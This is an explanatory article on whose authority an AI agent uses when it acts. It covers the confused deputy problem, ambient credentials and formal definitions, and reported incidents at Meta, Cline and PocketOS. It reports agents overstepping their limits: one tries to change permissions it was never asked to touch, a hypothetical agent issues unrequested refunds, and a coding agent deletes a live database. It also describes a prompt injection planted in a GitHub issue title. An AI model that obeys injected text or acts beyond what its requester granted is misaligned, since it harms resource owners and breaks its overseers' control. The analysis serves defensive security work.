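# Requester, executing account, resource owner and approver: whose authority an AI agent uses when it acts

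## Who are the four parties when an AI agent carries out a task?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) chooses and carries out actions in other software to complete a task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". Its examples range from managing calendars to deploying software. Because an agent changes records and sends messages as well as answering questions, someone has to decide what it may do and on whose behalf.

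The agent acts through tools, which are functions that do things like search a ledger, send an email or run a command. When a person types a request, the runtime (the ordinary program wrapped around the model) passes the text to the model along with a description of each tool. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and fills in its inputs. The runtime executes the call on the real system and returns the result to the model, which may issue more calls until the task is complete. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks tool calls because that is where text turns into action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

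Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that users usually state a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information. Two routes to the same goal can touch different data and have different effects, and permission for one need not cover the other. A developer gives an example in *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update. His team was testing an assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request form within seconds and tried to change the permission directly, although nobody had told it to.

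A task carried out by an AI agent involves up to four parties. The *requester* is the person or program whose request starts the task. The *executing account* is the identity the agent uses when it calls a system. The *resource owner* is the party entitled to decide who may use the data, account or system that a call accesses. The *approver* is the party whose consent a rule requires before a particular action, though many actions need no approver. The *deployer*, which is not counted among the four, is the organisation that sets up the agent and gives it its accounts and tools.

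The language model is not one of the four parties because it has no authority of its own. Surapani and colleagues treat a model's decision to call a tool as a proposal that the surrounding system must still check against somebody's authority. They also observe that the program choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the call may all be separate. In older software, one signed-in user was usually responsible for the whole sequence, so it rarely mattered which part of it a security check examined.

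### The vocabulary of access control

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource. Its basic unit is the *principal*, any entity whose authority a system can represent, limit and audit. In Windows, according to Microsoft's *Security Principal*, a principal is typically a user but can also be a computer or a service. Dana, who appears below, and the account that her company's agent runs under are both principals.

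*Authentication* establishes which principal is making a call. NIST's *Glossary* defines it as proving possession and control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key. *Authorisation* is the separate decision to allow access. The opinion piece in Biometric Update illustrates the difference with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her access to a dashboard. Her sign-in identifies her and her request specifies what she wants, but neither determines what the agent may do for her.

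A *credential* is a key, token or password used to prove an identity. The receiving system treats whoever presents it successfully as the identity it belongs to. Some credentials are weak proof. An API key, for example, is a fixed string of characters that one program presents to another, and *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post based partly on public comments, notes that any person or service with access to the key can make the call. A *service credential* proves that a call comes from the executing account. In the *aiAuthZ* gateway, the service token identifies the runtime and never a user, who needs a separate key.

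The executing account is often a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than to any one person. Companies used service accounts long before AI agents existed, for jobs such as nightly backups. Surapani and colleagues write that a conventional service account runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, whereas an agent under the same kind of account interprets goals and picks its tools as it goes. A *scope* is the named set of operations that a token permits. Scopes can be very broad. For example, one permission in Microsoft's cloud services is called Files.Read.All.

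### When one person fills several roles

One person can hold several of the four roles. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard for giving one application limited access to a person's data in another, describes a woman who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She is the requester because she wants the prints, the resource owner because she controls the photos, and the approver because she consents. Only the printing service is a separate party. This overlap is built into the standard, which defines the application as acting "on behalf of the resource owner and with its authorization" and has no separate role for a requester who does not own the resource.

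When an agent runs on a personal laptop, the user can fill all four roles, since the agent runs under the user's login and works on the user's files. But NIST warns in its blog post that agents in this arrangement impersonate the user, act with broad access, and may do things "without the full understanding or consent of the user". For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet has not asked it to delete her old email, though her login permits both.

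It is harder to tell whose authority an AI agent is using in an office, where different parties hold the four roles. An employee makes the request, the agent uses an account that belongs to a shared system, another department owns the data, and a manager may have to approve the action. A fictional case shows the consequences.

### Dana's request

Dana, an account manager, asks her company's AI agent to list one customer's unpaid invoices. The agent uses a service account that can read invoices, edit invoices, issue refunds, read payroll, read bank details, pay invoices, delete records and change permissions in the accounting system. These eight are the account's *held privileges*, everything it is technically able to do. Dana personally has the right to do the first three. Her request covers only reading invoices, which is her *grant*, what the requester authorised for this task. A grant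 may be less than the requester could do herself. The finance department owns the ledger, and the controller, who heads the accounting staff, must approve payments.

| Privilege | Executing account holds it | Dana has it | Dana granted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit invoices | yes | yes | no |
| Issue refunds | yes | yes | no |
| Read payroll | yes | no | no |
| Read bank details | yes | no | no |
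| Pay invoices | yes | no | no |
| Delete records | yes | no | no |
| Change permissions | yes | no | no |

While the agent works on Dana's request, the account lets it do eight things, seven of them without her authorisation. Dana lacks the privileges for five of the seven, including reading payroll and changing permissions. She has the privileges for the other two, editing invoices and issuing refunds, but did not grant them to the agent.

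Security staff tend to worry about the gap of five, because it lets an ordinary employee reach payroll through the agent. The gap of two is easier to miss. If the agent issued a refund to Dana's customer without her asking for one, the refund would pass a check of her rights, because she may issue refunds. Dana can close the gap of two by extending her grant, for example to include a refund, but she cannot add payroll, because she cannot pass on a right that she does not have.

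Counting privileges somewhat understates the excess access, because the eighth privilege, "Read invoices", is also wider than the grant. It covers every customer, but Dana asked only about one customer's unpaid invoices. An agent that browsed through all the invoices in the ledger would have overstepped without using any of the other seven privileges.

A company gives an agent this much access partly because Dana is not the only person who uses it. The same account has to serve the clerk who pays suppliers and the administrator who clears out old records, so the deployer gives it roughly the sum of what all of them might need. An older reason is that companies grant privileges by job role, as with Dana's three rights. Security engineers have long aimed at *least privilege*, which means giving a program or person only the access the work requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission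 Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the ideal of doing this task by task to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and explains that companies settled for job roles because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task. Agents add a difficulty because the deployer cannot fully predict which calls a goal will lead to, and Booth and colleagues list establishing least privilege under those conditions as an open question.

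The available figures suggest that accounts usually have more privilege than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of several cloud platforms, in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but both describe the kind of accounts companies are now giving agents. The first figure comes from a company with a commercial interest, and some of the unused permissions it counts may still have been needed.

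### The rule for acting on a requester's authority

The example yields a rule. Write *H* for the held privileges of the account, *R* for the requester's own rights, *G* for the grant and *O* for what the resource owner's policy allows. The actions that the agent may take on the requester's authority are those that lie in all four sets:

*G* ∩ *R* ∩ *O* ∩ *H*

where the symbol ∩ means "in both". On top of this, each action must carry any approval that the owner requires for it. For Dana's request the result is a single operation, reading the invoices in question, and it needs no approval.

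Any one of the four sets can rule out an action. Suppose the agent notices a wrong due date while listing the invoices and corrects it. Dana may edit invoices and the account can do it, but she asked for a list, so the edit falls outside *G*. If she asks for a colleague's salary, the request covers the action and the account can perform it, but the action fails on *R* because she has no right to read payroll and asking does not create one. If Finance closed the ledger to all changes at the end of a quarter, an edit that she requested and could normally make would fail on *O*. If the deployer had left refunds out of the account's permissions, a refund for her customer would fail on *H*, whatever her own rights. Payments also need the controller's approval. A clerk with the right to pay suppliers could ask the agent to pay one, and the payment might lie in all four sets but still have to wait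 for that approval.

The literature supports the individual parts of this rule more than the rule as a whole. Zhou and Zhang define a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within organisational policy, which ties *G* to *R* and *O*. They treat approval separately, as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant, and they insist that a tool's availability shows only what an agent can call. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the deployer's policy forbids, and that a deployer may expose tools a given user has no authority to use.

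Microsoft already applies part of the rule. In what it calls delegated access, an application acts on behalf of a signed-in user. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the effective permission as the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do, which is *R* ∩ *H* in the terms used here. An agent working for Dana this way would have three privileges instead of eight, which would close the gap of five but leave the gap of two. Users do consent to such applications, but according to Microsoft, the system prompts for consent at sign-in only if it finds no earlier record of it. Dana's consent in March to an application that can edit invoices is therefore little evidence that Dana wanted one edited this morning.

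Of the four sets, only *H* is enforced automatically, because a call that exceeds the account's privileges fails. Checking the others takes information that the accounting system may not have. Dana's rights and Finance's rules are recorded somewhere, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues for limiting agents by such existing policies instead of recreating them for agents. Her grant is recorded only in the sentence she typed. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about an instruction like "triage these tickets", which expresses a goal but sets no boundary that a machine can check. Tokens that name both the user and the agent, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends, can carry some of the missing information to the accounting system. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues also asked the public how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action. The page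 for their project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which is run by NIST's NCCoE, still has the status "Soliciting Comments".

### Authority that belongs to the account itself

An account sometimes acts without a requester. For example, finance may want the agent to check the ledger every night and flag invoices more than sixty days overdue, without anyone having to ask each time. The account then acts on *standing authority*, which the deployer or owner gave it for its own duties, independent of any one request. Standards and products have supported this for years. Hardt allows an application to obtain access "on its own behalf" or under an arrangement made beforehand, and Microsoft offers app-only access, with no user signed in, for work such as automation and backup.

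The same permission can allow far more access in one mode than in the other. With delegated access, Files.Read.All lets an application read the files that the signed-in user can open, but with app-only access it lets the application read any file in the organisation. This broader access is reasonable for a backup program, which has to copy everything, and only an administrator can consent to it.

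Standing authority still has to come from someone. According to a NATO text on access control, a program can request access, but each operation a computer performs must be on behalf of a person or organisation with the authority for it. For the nightly check, the duty Finance assigned takes the place of Dana's grant and rights. The owner's policy, the account's limits and any required approval still apply.

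One account can hold both kinds of authority, so the same action can be proper at one time and improper at another. At two in the morning, the account's duties may include deleting invoices that have passed their legal retention period. At nine, while the agent is working on Dana's list, the account can still delete records, but neither Dana nor her request authorizes it to. Security researchers use the term *confused deputy* for a program that uses its own privileges in this way for a party not entitled to them, because it cannot tell whose authority applies.

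## Why does a valid service credential not show that the requester authorised the action?

The term *confused deputy* comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The accident involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. A customer destroyed the company's billing records even though the operating system's security check worked as designed. Norm Hardy described the accident about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

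### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. To learn which features of the programming language people used, the company's programmers made the compiler record statistics in another file in that directory, (SYSX)STAT. Staff gave the compiler permission to write there through a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

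SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. The accident happened in four steps:

1. A user who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found the licence and opened the file.
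4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The check in the third step correctly found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and nobody had stolen or forged anything. But the check covered only the compiler's rights, and the user had no right to change the billing records.

Hardy looked for a piece of code that was at fault and could not find one. The compiler could have refused output files in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before that directory had a name, and some users might have had legitimate access to it. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when written and became wrong later, when staff gave the compiler its licence. Noticing this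 would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Changing the operating system's rules for opening files did not work well either. Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke legitimate uses of other programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

He attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It ran with the user's rights, which were meant for writing the debugging output, and with the licence from Tymshare, which was meant for writing the statistics. The programmers knew which authority they intended for each write, but the compiler had no way to specify it. It requested files by name, and the licence let it open any file in SYSX, regardless of who had supplied the name.

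Dana's agent is in the same position, with more sources of authority. It uses the same account to run the finance department's nightly check and to serve account managers, clerks and administrators. When it issues a refund, the call doesn't specify which of them it is acting for.

### Ambient authority

*Ambient authority* is privilege that applies automatically to whatever a program names, without the program specifying which authority it is using. The compiler's licence was ambient because it applied automatically when the compiler named a file in SYSX. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay about attacks on websites, compares ambient authority to processor time and memory, which programmers rarely mention because the computer supplies them.

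A web browser can send valid credentials with a request its user never authorised. When a customer logs in to a bank, the bank's site stores a small piece of identifying data, called a cookie, in the browser, which attaches it to later requests to that site. A malicious page the customer then opens can make the browser send the bank a transfer request. Unless the site guards against this, the browser attaches the cookie as usual, and the bank receives the request with valid proof of the customer's identity. Security engineers call this attack *cross-site request forgery*. A passage in Schneier on Security's *New Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* explains that websites typically verify that a request came from an authorised user's browser, but not that the user authorised it.

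An agent's service credential often works like a browser cookie. The runtime adds the same credential to every tool call, so the model does not select whose authority a call uses. The accounting system checks only whether the service account may perform the operation.

Careful input checks would not have prevented the Tymshare failure, because (SYSX)BILL was a valid file name, yet developers often attribute such failures to a bug in the program. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (Miller, 2026), a mailing-list thread, several specialists correct a chatbot's account, which recommended checking inputs more carefully and giving programs fewer privileges. Alan Karp prefers a one-line definition: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Jonathan Shapiro adds that the deputy has no way to connect the resource with the particular permission it intends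 to use.

Karp also says that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one. That seems too strong as practical advice, since an agent whose account cannot read payroll data cannot leak it. But he is right that reducing privileges does not remove the confusion. If the deployer limited Dana's agent to reading invoices and issuing refunds, the agent could still issue a refund that nobody had requested. Karp does not think the deputy should look up what each requester is allowed to do either, because in many situations knowing this could violate company policy or even the law, and he gives the example of HIPAA, the US law that protects health records.

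### Two requests that lead to the same call

The same argument applies to an agent that can issue refunds. In one case, Dana asks the agent to list her customer's unpaid invoices and to refund a duplicate payment on invoice 4417. In another, she asks only for the list, but the agent notices the duplicate payment and refunds it without being asked. The accounting system receives the same call in both cases, with the same operation, invoice, amount and credential. If it checks only the contents of the call, it must either wrongly approve the refund Dana didn't request or wrongly refuse the one she did.

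Making the credential harder to steal would not help, because nobody stole it in either version. The accounting system's log would not help an auditor either, if it recorded only the call and the account that made it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that whether an action is secure depends on its context, including who asked for it, for what purpose and what has happened so far. For example, an instruction to delete a file can have the same wording whether it comes from a user who wants to tidy up or an attacker who wants to destroy data.

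Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives the argument a mathematical form. He represents each use of a privilege as a triple (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*), where *o* is the operation, *r* is the resource and *ℓ* is the *lineage*, the chain of causes that led to the action. Let *A* be a check that returns 1 to allow an action and 0 to refuse it. If the check depends only on whether the account holds the privilege, it ignores the lineage, so there is a function *B* for which

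*A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*) = *B*(*o*, *r*)

whatever *ℓ* is. Now take two uses of the same privilege with different lineages, *ℓ*₁ and *ℓ*₂. Then

*A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*₁) = *B*(*o*, *r*) = *A*(*o*, *r*, *ℓ*₂).

The check treats them alike, so any check that separates them must use some information about the lineage, such as a reference to what Dana asked for. The mathematics is simple, and Gallo acknowledges in a later paper, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026), that the result is an instance of a standard one. Gallo's substantive claim is that real systems often fit the premise, because an ordinary access token shows that its holder may read a file but not why the holder is reading it now. He adds that such systems often work anyway, because private networks and similar barriers keep out most requests from elsewhere.

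A valid credential does not prove that anybody requested a refund, but a refund call is some evidence that somebody did, because agents often do what people ask. Suppose that 98 of every 100 refund calls follow a real request. An accounting system that approved all 100 would be right 98 times. But it would be right because the agent usually acts on real requests, and the credential would be just as valid in the two cases where nobody had asked.

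### Chains of more than two parties

Tyler Close makes a related argument in *ACLs Don't* (2009). An *access control list* (ACL) records which principals may do what with a resource. Close argues that ACLs cannot produce correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information needed to make them is lost as messages pass between the principals.

If Dana issues a refund in the accounting system herself, she is both the caller and the requester, so the system can check her against its list of who may issue refunds. If she asks an agent to do it, her name and wording are in her message to the agent. The agent then sends the accounting system a second message containing the operation and proof of the agent's own identity. The system can still check whether the agent may issue refunds, but nothing in the second message connects the refund to Dana. If the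 agent first passes the work to another agent, yet another message separates Dana from the accounting system.

Close traces two kinds of web attack, cross-site request forgery and clickjacking, to this flaw. In clickjacking, a malicious page places an invisible button from another site on top of something harmless. Waterken gives the example of people who think they are playing a game when their clicks are starting a recording on their webcam. The button responds to a genuine click from a user who never meant to press it.

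Close submitted *ACLs don't* to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, which rejected it, according to the paper's page on his site. HP Labs issued a version as a technical report. Close also wrote that the deficiency was already well documented in published work, though not widely understood.

His claim concerns lists that use only the caller's identity. A company can also include Dana's name in the agent's calls, so that the accounting system can look up both parties. As with Microsoft's delegated access, this would prevent the agent from reading payroll for her but not from issuing the unrequested refund. The accounting system needs information about what she asked for, as well as who she is, to distinguish the two versions of the morning.

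### Three definitions of a confused deputy

Three formal definitions from 2026 draw the boundary in different places. In Dana's case, they differ in whether they cover only the five things she has no right to do, or also the two she may do but did not request.

Siu and colleagues represent permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from a party to a resource means that the party may access it. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource that it has an arrow to but the user who started the task does not. In their example, a user without access to the human resources database asks for all employees' salaries, and the agent uses its own access to fetch them. This definition covers Dana's agent reading payroll for her. It does not cover the unrequested refund, because Dana may issue refunds herself. It could also miss some of the gap of five, because the arrows do not specify operations.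 Dana has access to invoices but may not delete them, so the graph would need a separate entry for the deletion tool.

Their framework does cover the refund, but in different terms. *Action alignment* requires each action to serve the user's objective, and *task alignment* requires the same of the whole sequence. They describe a cooking assistant that is supposed to order ingredients but adds a skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular pan. No outsider told it to buy the skillet, but it still spent the user's money without authorisation. An agent that issues a refund when Dana wanted a list makes the same kind of mistake.

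However, an action can serve the requester's objective without the requester having authorised it. Refunding a duplicate payment, for example, might well help Dana with her customer. This distinction is hard to capture in a formula, as an example from Siu and colleagues shows. Text on a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though the purchase serves the task. But their combined formula accepts an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow the purchase.

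The definition in Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* also requires the request to cause the action. A confused deputy occurs when a user who lacks the privilege to perform an operation on a resource sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy performs the operation as a consequence of that request. This definition applies if Dana's nine o'clock request leads the agent to delete old invoices. It does not apply when the account deletes them at two in the morning as part of its own duties, because no request from Dana caused the deletion. The unrequested refund is again outside the definition, since Dana has that privilege.

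In *Beyond Proof of Possession*, Gallo replaces the requester's rights with *C*₀, the set of privileges that a particular request starts with. A confused deputy occurs when a request causes an action that uses a privilege (*o*, *r*) that is not in *C*₀ and that the deputy has from some other source. For Dana's request, *C*₀ contains only reading her customer's unpaid invoices. Her request caused a refund, which is outside *C*₀, and the account has the refund privilege independently, so the definition applies. Gallo notes that this version also covers privileges that the requester has but deliberately left out of the request.

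| What the agent does during Dana's task | Siu and colleagues | Gallo, *Proof-of-Continuity* | Gallo, *Beyond Proof of Possession* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads payroll, which Dana may not do | covered | covered | covered |
| Issues a refund, which Dana may do but did not request | not covered | not covered | covered |
| Reads other customers' invoices, which Dana may do but did not request | not covered | not covered | covered |

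The broader definition depends on how the system fills in *C*₀. Suppose Dana asks for a colleague's salary and the system copies whatever she asks for into *C*₀. The set then includes reading payroll, so the broader definition misses a case that the two narrower ones cover. When Gallo compares his definitions, he avoids this by assuming that the system selects *C*₀ from rights the requester already has. In Dana's example, *C*₀ has to be *G* ∩ *R*, not *G* alone.

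Someone also has to turn Dana's sentence into a set of privileges, a step Gallo's theory doesn't cover. His proof that a system can completely exclude confused deputies also assumes, among other things, that the system checks every action and attributes it to the request that caused it.

### Has the deployer already authorised the action?

A deployer could object that the company authorised the agent's refund when it set up the account. The company gave the account the refund privilege on purpose, knowing that the agent would use it, and the credential proves that the call came from that account.

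A valid service credential shows that the company deploying the agent authorised it to perform a class of duties, such as issuing refunds requested by someone entitled to request them. The company did not decide anything about invoice 4417, and it could not make Dana's decision for her. The accounting system checks that the agent's account may issue refunds, but not that someone entitled to request this one did so. Tymshare had the same problem with its compiler, which needed to write one statistics file but had to be given permission to write to the whole directory. That permission made it possible to overwrite the billing records, but it would be odd to say that Tymshare had authorised a customer to do so.

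The objection is stronger if the deployer wants the agent to use its own judgement. Finance could decide, for example, that the agent may refund any duplicate payment under $50 without waiting for a request. Under this standing authority, a valid credential on a $30 refund would be reasonable evidence that the company had authorised it, provided there was a duplicate payment. It would still be no evidence that Dana had authorised it. The distinction matters if the refund was a mistake, because finance would be responsible for the rule and Dana should not have to explain a refund she never requested.

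Dana can also give the agent discretion herself. "Sort out this customer's account" is a wider request than "list the unpaid invoices", and it might include a refund. Deciding whether it does requires interpreting her words in context, since the credential is the same either way.

### Services that do what the requester cannot

Many services exist to do things that the requester could not do personally, so a simple rule forbidding agents to do such things would block legitimate work. Tymshare's users had no authority to write to the statistics file themselves, but when they ran the compiler, it was right to write to that file. Someone who has forgotten a password cannot edit the password database, but a reset service can do so after checking the person's identity.

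The compiler is not a confused deputy when it writes to its statistics file, although all three formal definitions, read literally, would treat it as one because the user who ran it had no privilege for that write. Karp explains that the code updating the file acts for the compiler, not for the requester. Gallo refines his definition along similar lines by asking what the requester is entitled to *cause*, which may be more than the requester can do directly. For example, a customer may cause a payment through a payment gateway without having any authority inside the bank. The user's rights do not limit writes to the statistics file, because the statistics are part of the compiler's own housekeeping. The billing file is different because the user chose it as the target and was not entitled to cause a write to it.

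It is harder to tell who chose the target with an AI agent than with a compiler. The compiler wrote its debugging output to the file the user named, but an agent often finds its own targets as it works. When it comes across invoice 4417 while preparing Dana's list, it is unclear whether her request specified that invoice or the agent chose it.

A better rule is to specify whose authority each action rests on. Writing the statistics rests on Tymshare's authority, and writing the debugging output rests on the user's. The password reset rests on the service's standing authority, which applies only after a successful identity check for that same account. If the service checks one person's identity and then resets whichever account that person names, it becomes a confused deputy again.

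Tymshare tried a version of this rule. It added an operating system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose between the user's authority and its own before opening a file. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities to choose from, and the system had other kinds of authority besides file access. Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*, references that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it.

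Hats also work only if the program selects the right one. If a language model labels its own calls, a misleading document that leads it to issue a refund could also lead it to label the refund as one of finance's standing duties. Gallo acknowledges, more generally, that an executor under an attacker's influence may treat an action caused by a request as its own. He later describes Hardy's compiler as doing this when it wrote the billing file on its own authority, as if this were housekeeping. A stated authority is therefore useful only if the receiving system can check it against something the agent cannot alter, such as a record of Dana's request.

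### When a credential is good evidence

A credential can be good evidence of what the requester authorised if it was issued for one requester and one task. Suppose Dana asks for the refund on invoice 4417, and a system outside the agent's control issues a token that permits only that refund, for that amount, once, within the next ten minutes. If she asks for a list instead, no such token exists. The two requests no longer lead to the same call, so the accounting system can tell them apart.

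This fits the two-histories argument, because the token gives the check some information about the lineage. Gallo makes the same observation about timestamps, single-use numbers, and tokens tied to a particular context. Many websites similarly defend against cross-site request forgery by placing an unguessable secret in their forms. Waterken explains that an attacker who does not know the secret cannot construct a request that the server will accept. The cookie identifies the browser, and the secret connects the request to a form that the site supplied.

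Such a token shows that Dana authorised the refund only if it is checked, issued and scoped properly. The accounting system has to check the token's restrictions, or the token is no better than an ordinary credential. The token also has to be issued in response to Dana's request. If the agent can obtain a refund token whenever it asks for one, the token shows only that the agent asked. Finally, the token has to be specific to the refund Dana requested. A token that allowed any refund on her behalf this week would permit the one she wanted on invoice 4417, but also one she did not want on invoice 4418.

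An ordinary service credential can also be good evidence when the account has only one job. A nightly backup program runs the same code every time, for one department and one purpose, so a call with its credential is almost certainly part of the backup. The credential is much weaker evidence when the deployer puts an agent behind the same kind of account and lets the whole office send it requests, because a call then has more than one likely explanation.

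## What has gone wrong when these parties were confused?

In at least five publicly reported incidents between December 2025 and July 2026, a system treated an agent's access as proof of someone's permission. At Meta and at Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, outsiders made the requests, and software carried them out using privileges the outsiders lacked. At the software company PocketOS and in OpenAI's own tests, agents went well beyond the honest aims of the people who set the task. An interruption at Amazon Web Services probably also involved an agent overstepping, though the evidence is weaker.

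Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved or the people who suffered the damage, and all of them have an interest in who is blamed.

### Strangers who reset Instagram passwords

Meta had an AI-assisted support tool, High Touch Support, that could email a password reset link to people locked out of Instagram. From 17 April to 31 May 2026, strangers used it to get into other people's accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system did not properly check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, so it sent the link to the stranger. The stranger could then choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

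The strangers were the requesters and the Instagram users were the resource owners. The executing account was the identity under which Meta's recovery system issues reset links. No person had to approve a reset, so the system relied on the email address to connect the requester to the owner. The tool had permission to ask for reset links and the recovery system accepted its requests, but nothing compared the two addresses.

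Least privilege would not have helped much here, because the tool's job required it to start password resets. A reset service's standing authority depends on an identity check, which Meta's system did not enforce.

Meta reported that 20,225 people were affected, 30 of them in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its figure of 37 people for that state an upper bound, because some owners may have reset their own passwords. The same presumably applies to the total. However, Meta counted only people who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered, so the number of reset links that went to the wrong address could be higher.

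The intruders could read private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to users on 12 June, warns that the intruders may also have entered linked Facebook and Threads accounts. SecurityWeek lists the Obama White House and the retailer Sephora among the reported victims, and mentions reports that attackers sold prominent accounts on the dark web.

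Meta and the press describe the cause differently. Meta says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate code path. SecurityWeek says hackers took over accounts by asking Meta's chatbot to link their own email addresses to the targeted accounts. Both can be true, since the chatbot could have passed on each request as designed while the recovery system failed to check the address.

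Meta's planned repair fits its explanation. The company told Nebraska that it would fix the address check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. If strangers had persuaded a language model to ignore a rule, repairing ordinary code elsewhere would not have been enough. But Meta does not explain in the letter what part the model played, and "as intended" describes only one component. Meta had connected that component to a recovery system that would act on a stranger's unverified request, and the company took more than six weeks to notice.

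### A public post that reached Cline's release credentials

Cline makes a coding agent that runs inside code editors, and the company has announced 5 million installs. Its developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and reply to them. The security researcher adnanthekhan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that anyone could start this agent by opening an issue, and that the agent could run commands and read and change files.

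The maintainers wanted an agent to read issues on their behalf, but their setup inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions, so whoever wrote an issue could become the effective requester. This is an example of *prompt injection*, in which an agent treats text it reads as an instruction. The researcher tested the weakness on a copy of the project by putting an instruction in a title, and the agent followed it in every attempt.

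The executing account was a GitHub workflow, a job that GitHub runs for a project when a set event occurs. Cline had limited the workflow's own GitHub credential, and the only secret the agent could reach directly was the key to its Anthropic account. The larger danger came from storage that the workflow shared with another job, which published a test version of Cline every night. An outsider who controlled the agent could use this storage to interfere with the nightly job and take its publishing credentials.

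Cline was the resource owner of the code and the published packages, and the programmers who installed the packages owned the computers they ran on. Maintainers were the approvers for production releases. Cline told the researcher that requiring their approval "helped reduce exposure", but the requirement applied only to the company's normal release process. The credentials for the nightly test versions could also publish production versions, because two of the marketplaces tie a credential to the publisher and Cline used a single package for both versions on the third. Someone with a nightly credential could therefore publish a production version without asking a maintainer.

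The researcher reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without a substantive reply, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow the same day and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public library of software packages. The release also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, on users' computers. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

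GitHub confirmed that the workflow's settings let any user start it, and npm confirmed that the token was valid. Neither checked whether an issue's author was entitled to have commands run, or whether anyone at Cline had asked for version 2.3.0.

Cline and the researcher agree about the weakness and that the token was the exposed one. Cline accepted that the workflow's design "required hardening" and called its own slow response unacceptable. How the attacker got the token is less certain. The researcher had seen signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and presumes that the same person was responsible, but describes the issue-sorting agent only as the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry also qualifies this link with "reportedly". The tests showed that a stranger could control the agent, but the agent's part in the release of 17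 February is a reasonable inference.

Accounts of the harm differ. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) states, "No malicious code was delivered", since OpenClaw is a legitimate project and the rest of the package was unchanged. A reader who shared the post replied that installing OpenClaw did not seem benign. The reader has a point, because the owners of those computers had agreed to install only Cline, so OpenClaw was unauthorised even if it was harmless.

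### The test task that deleted PocketOS's live database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on, the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6.

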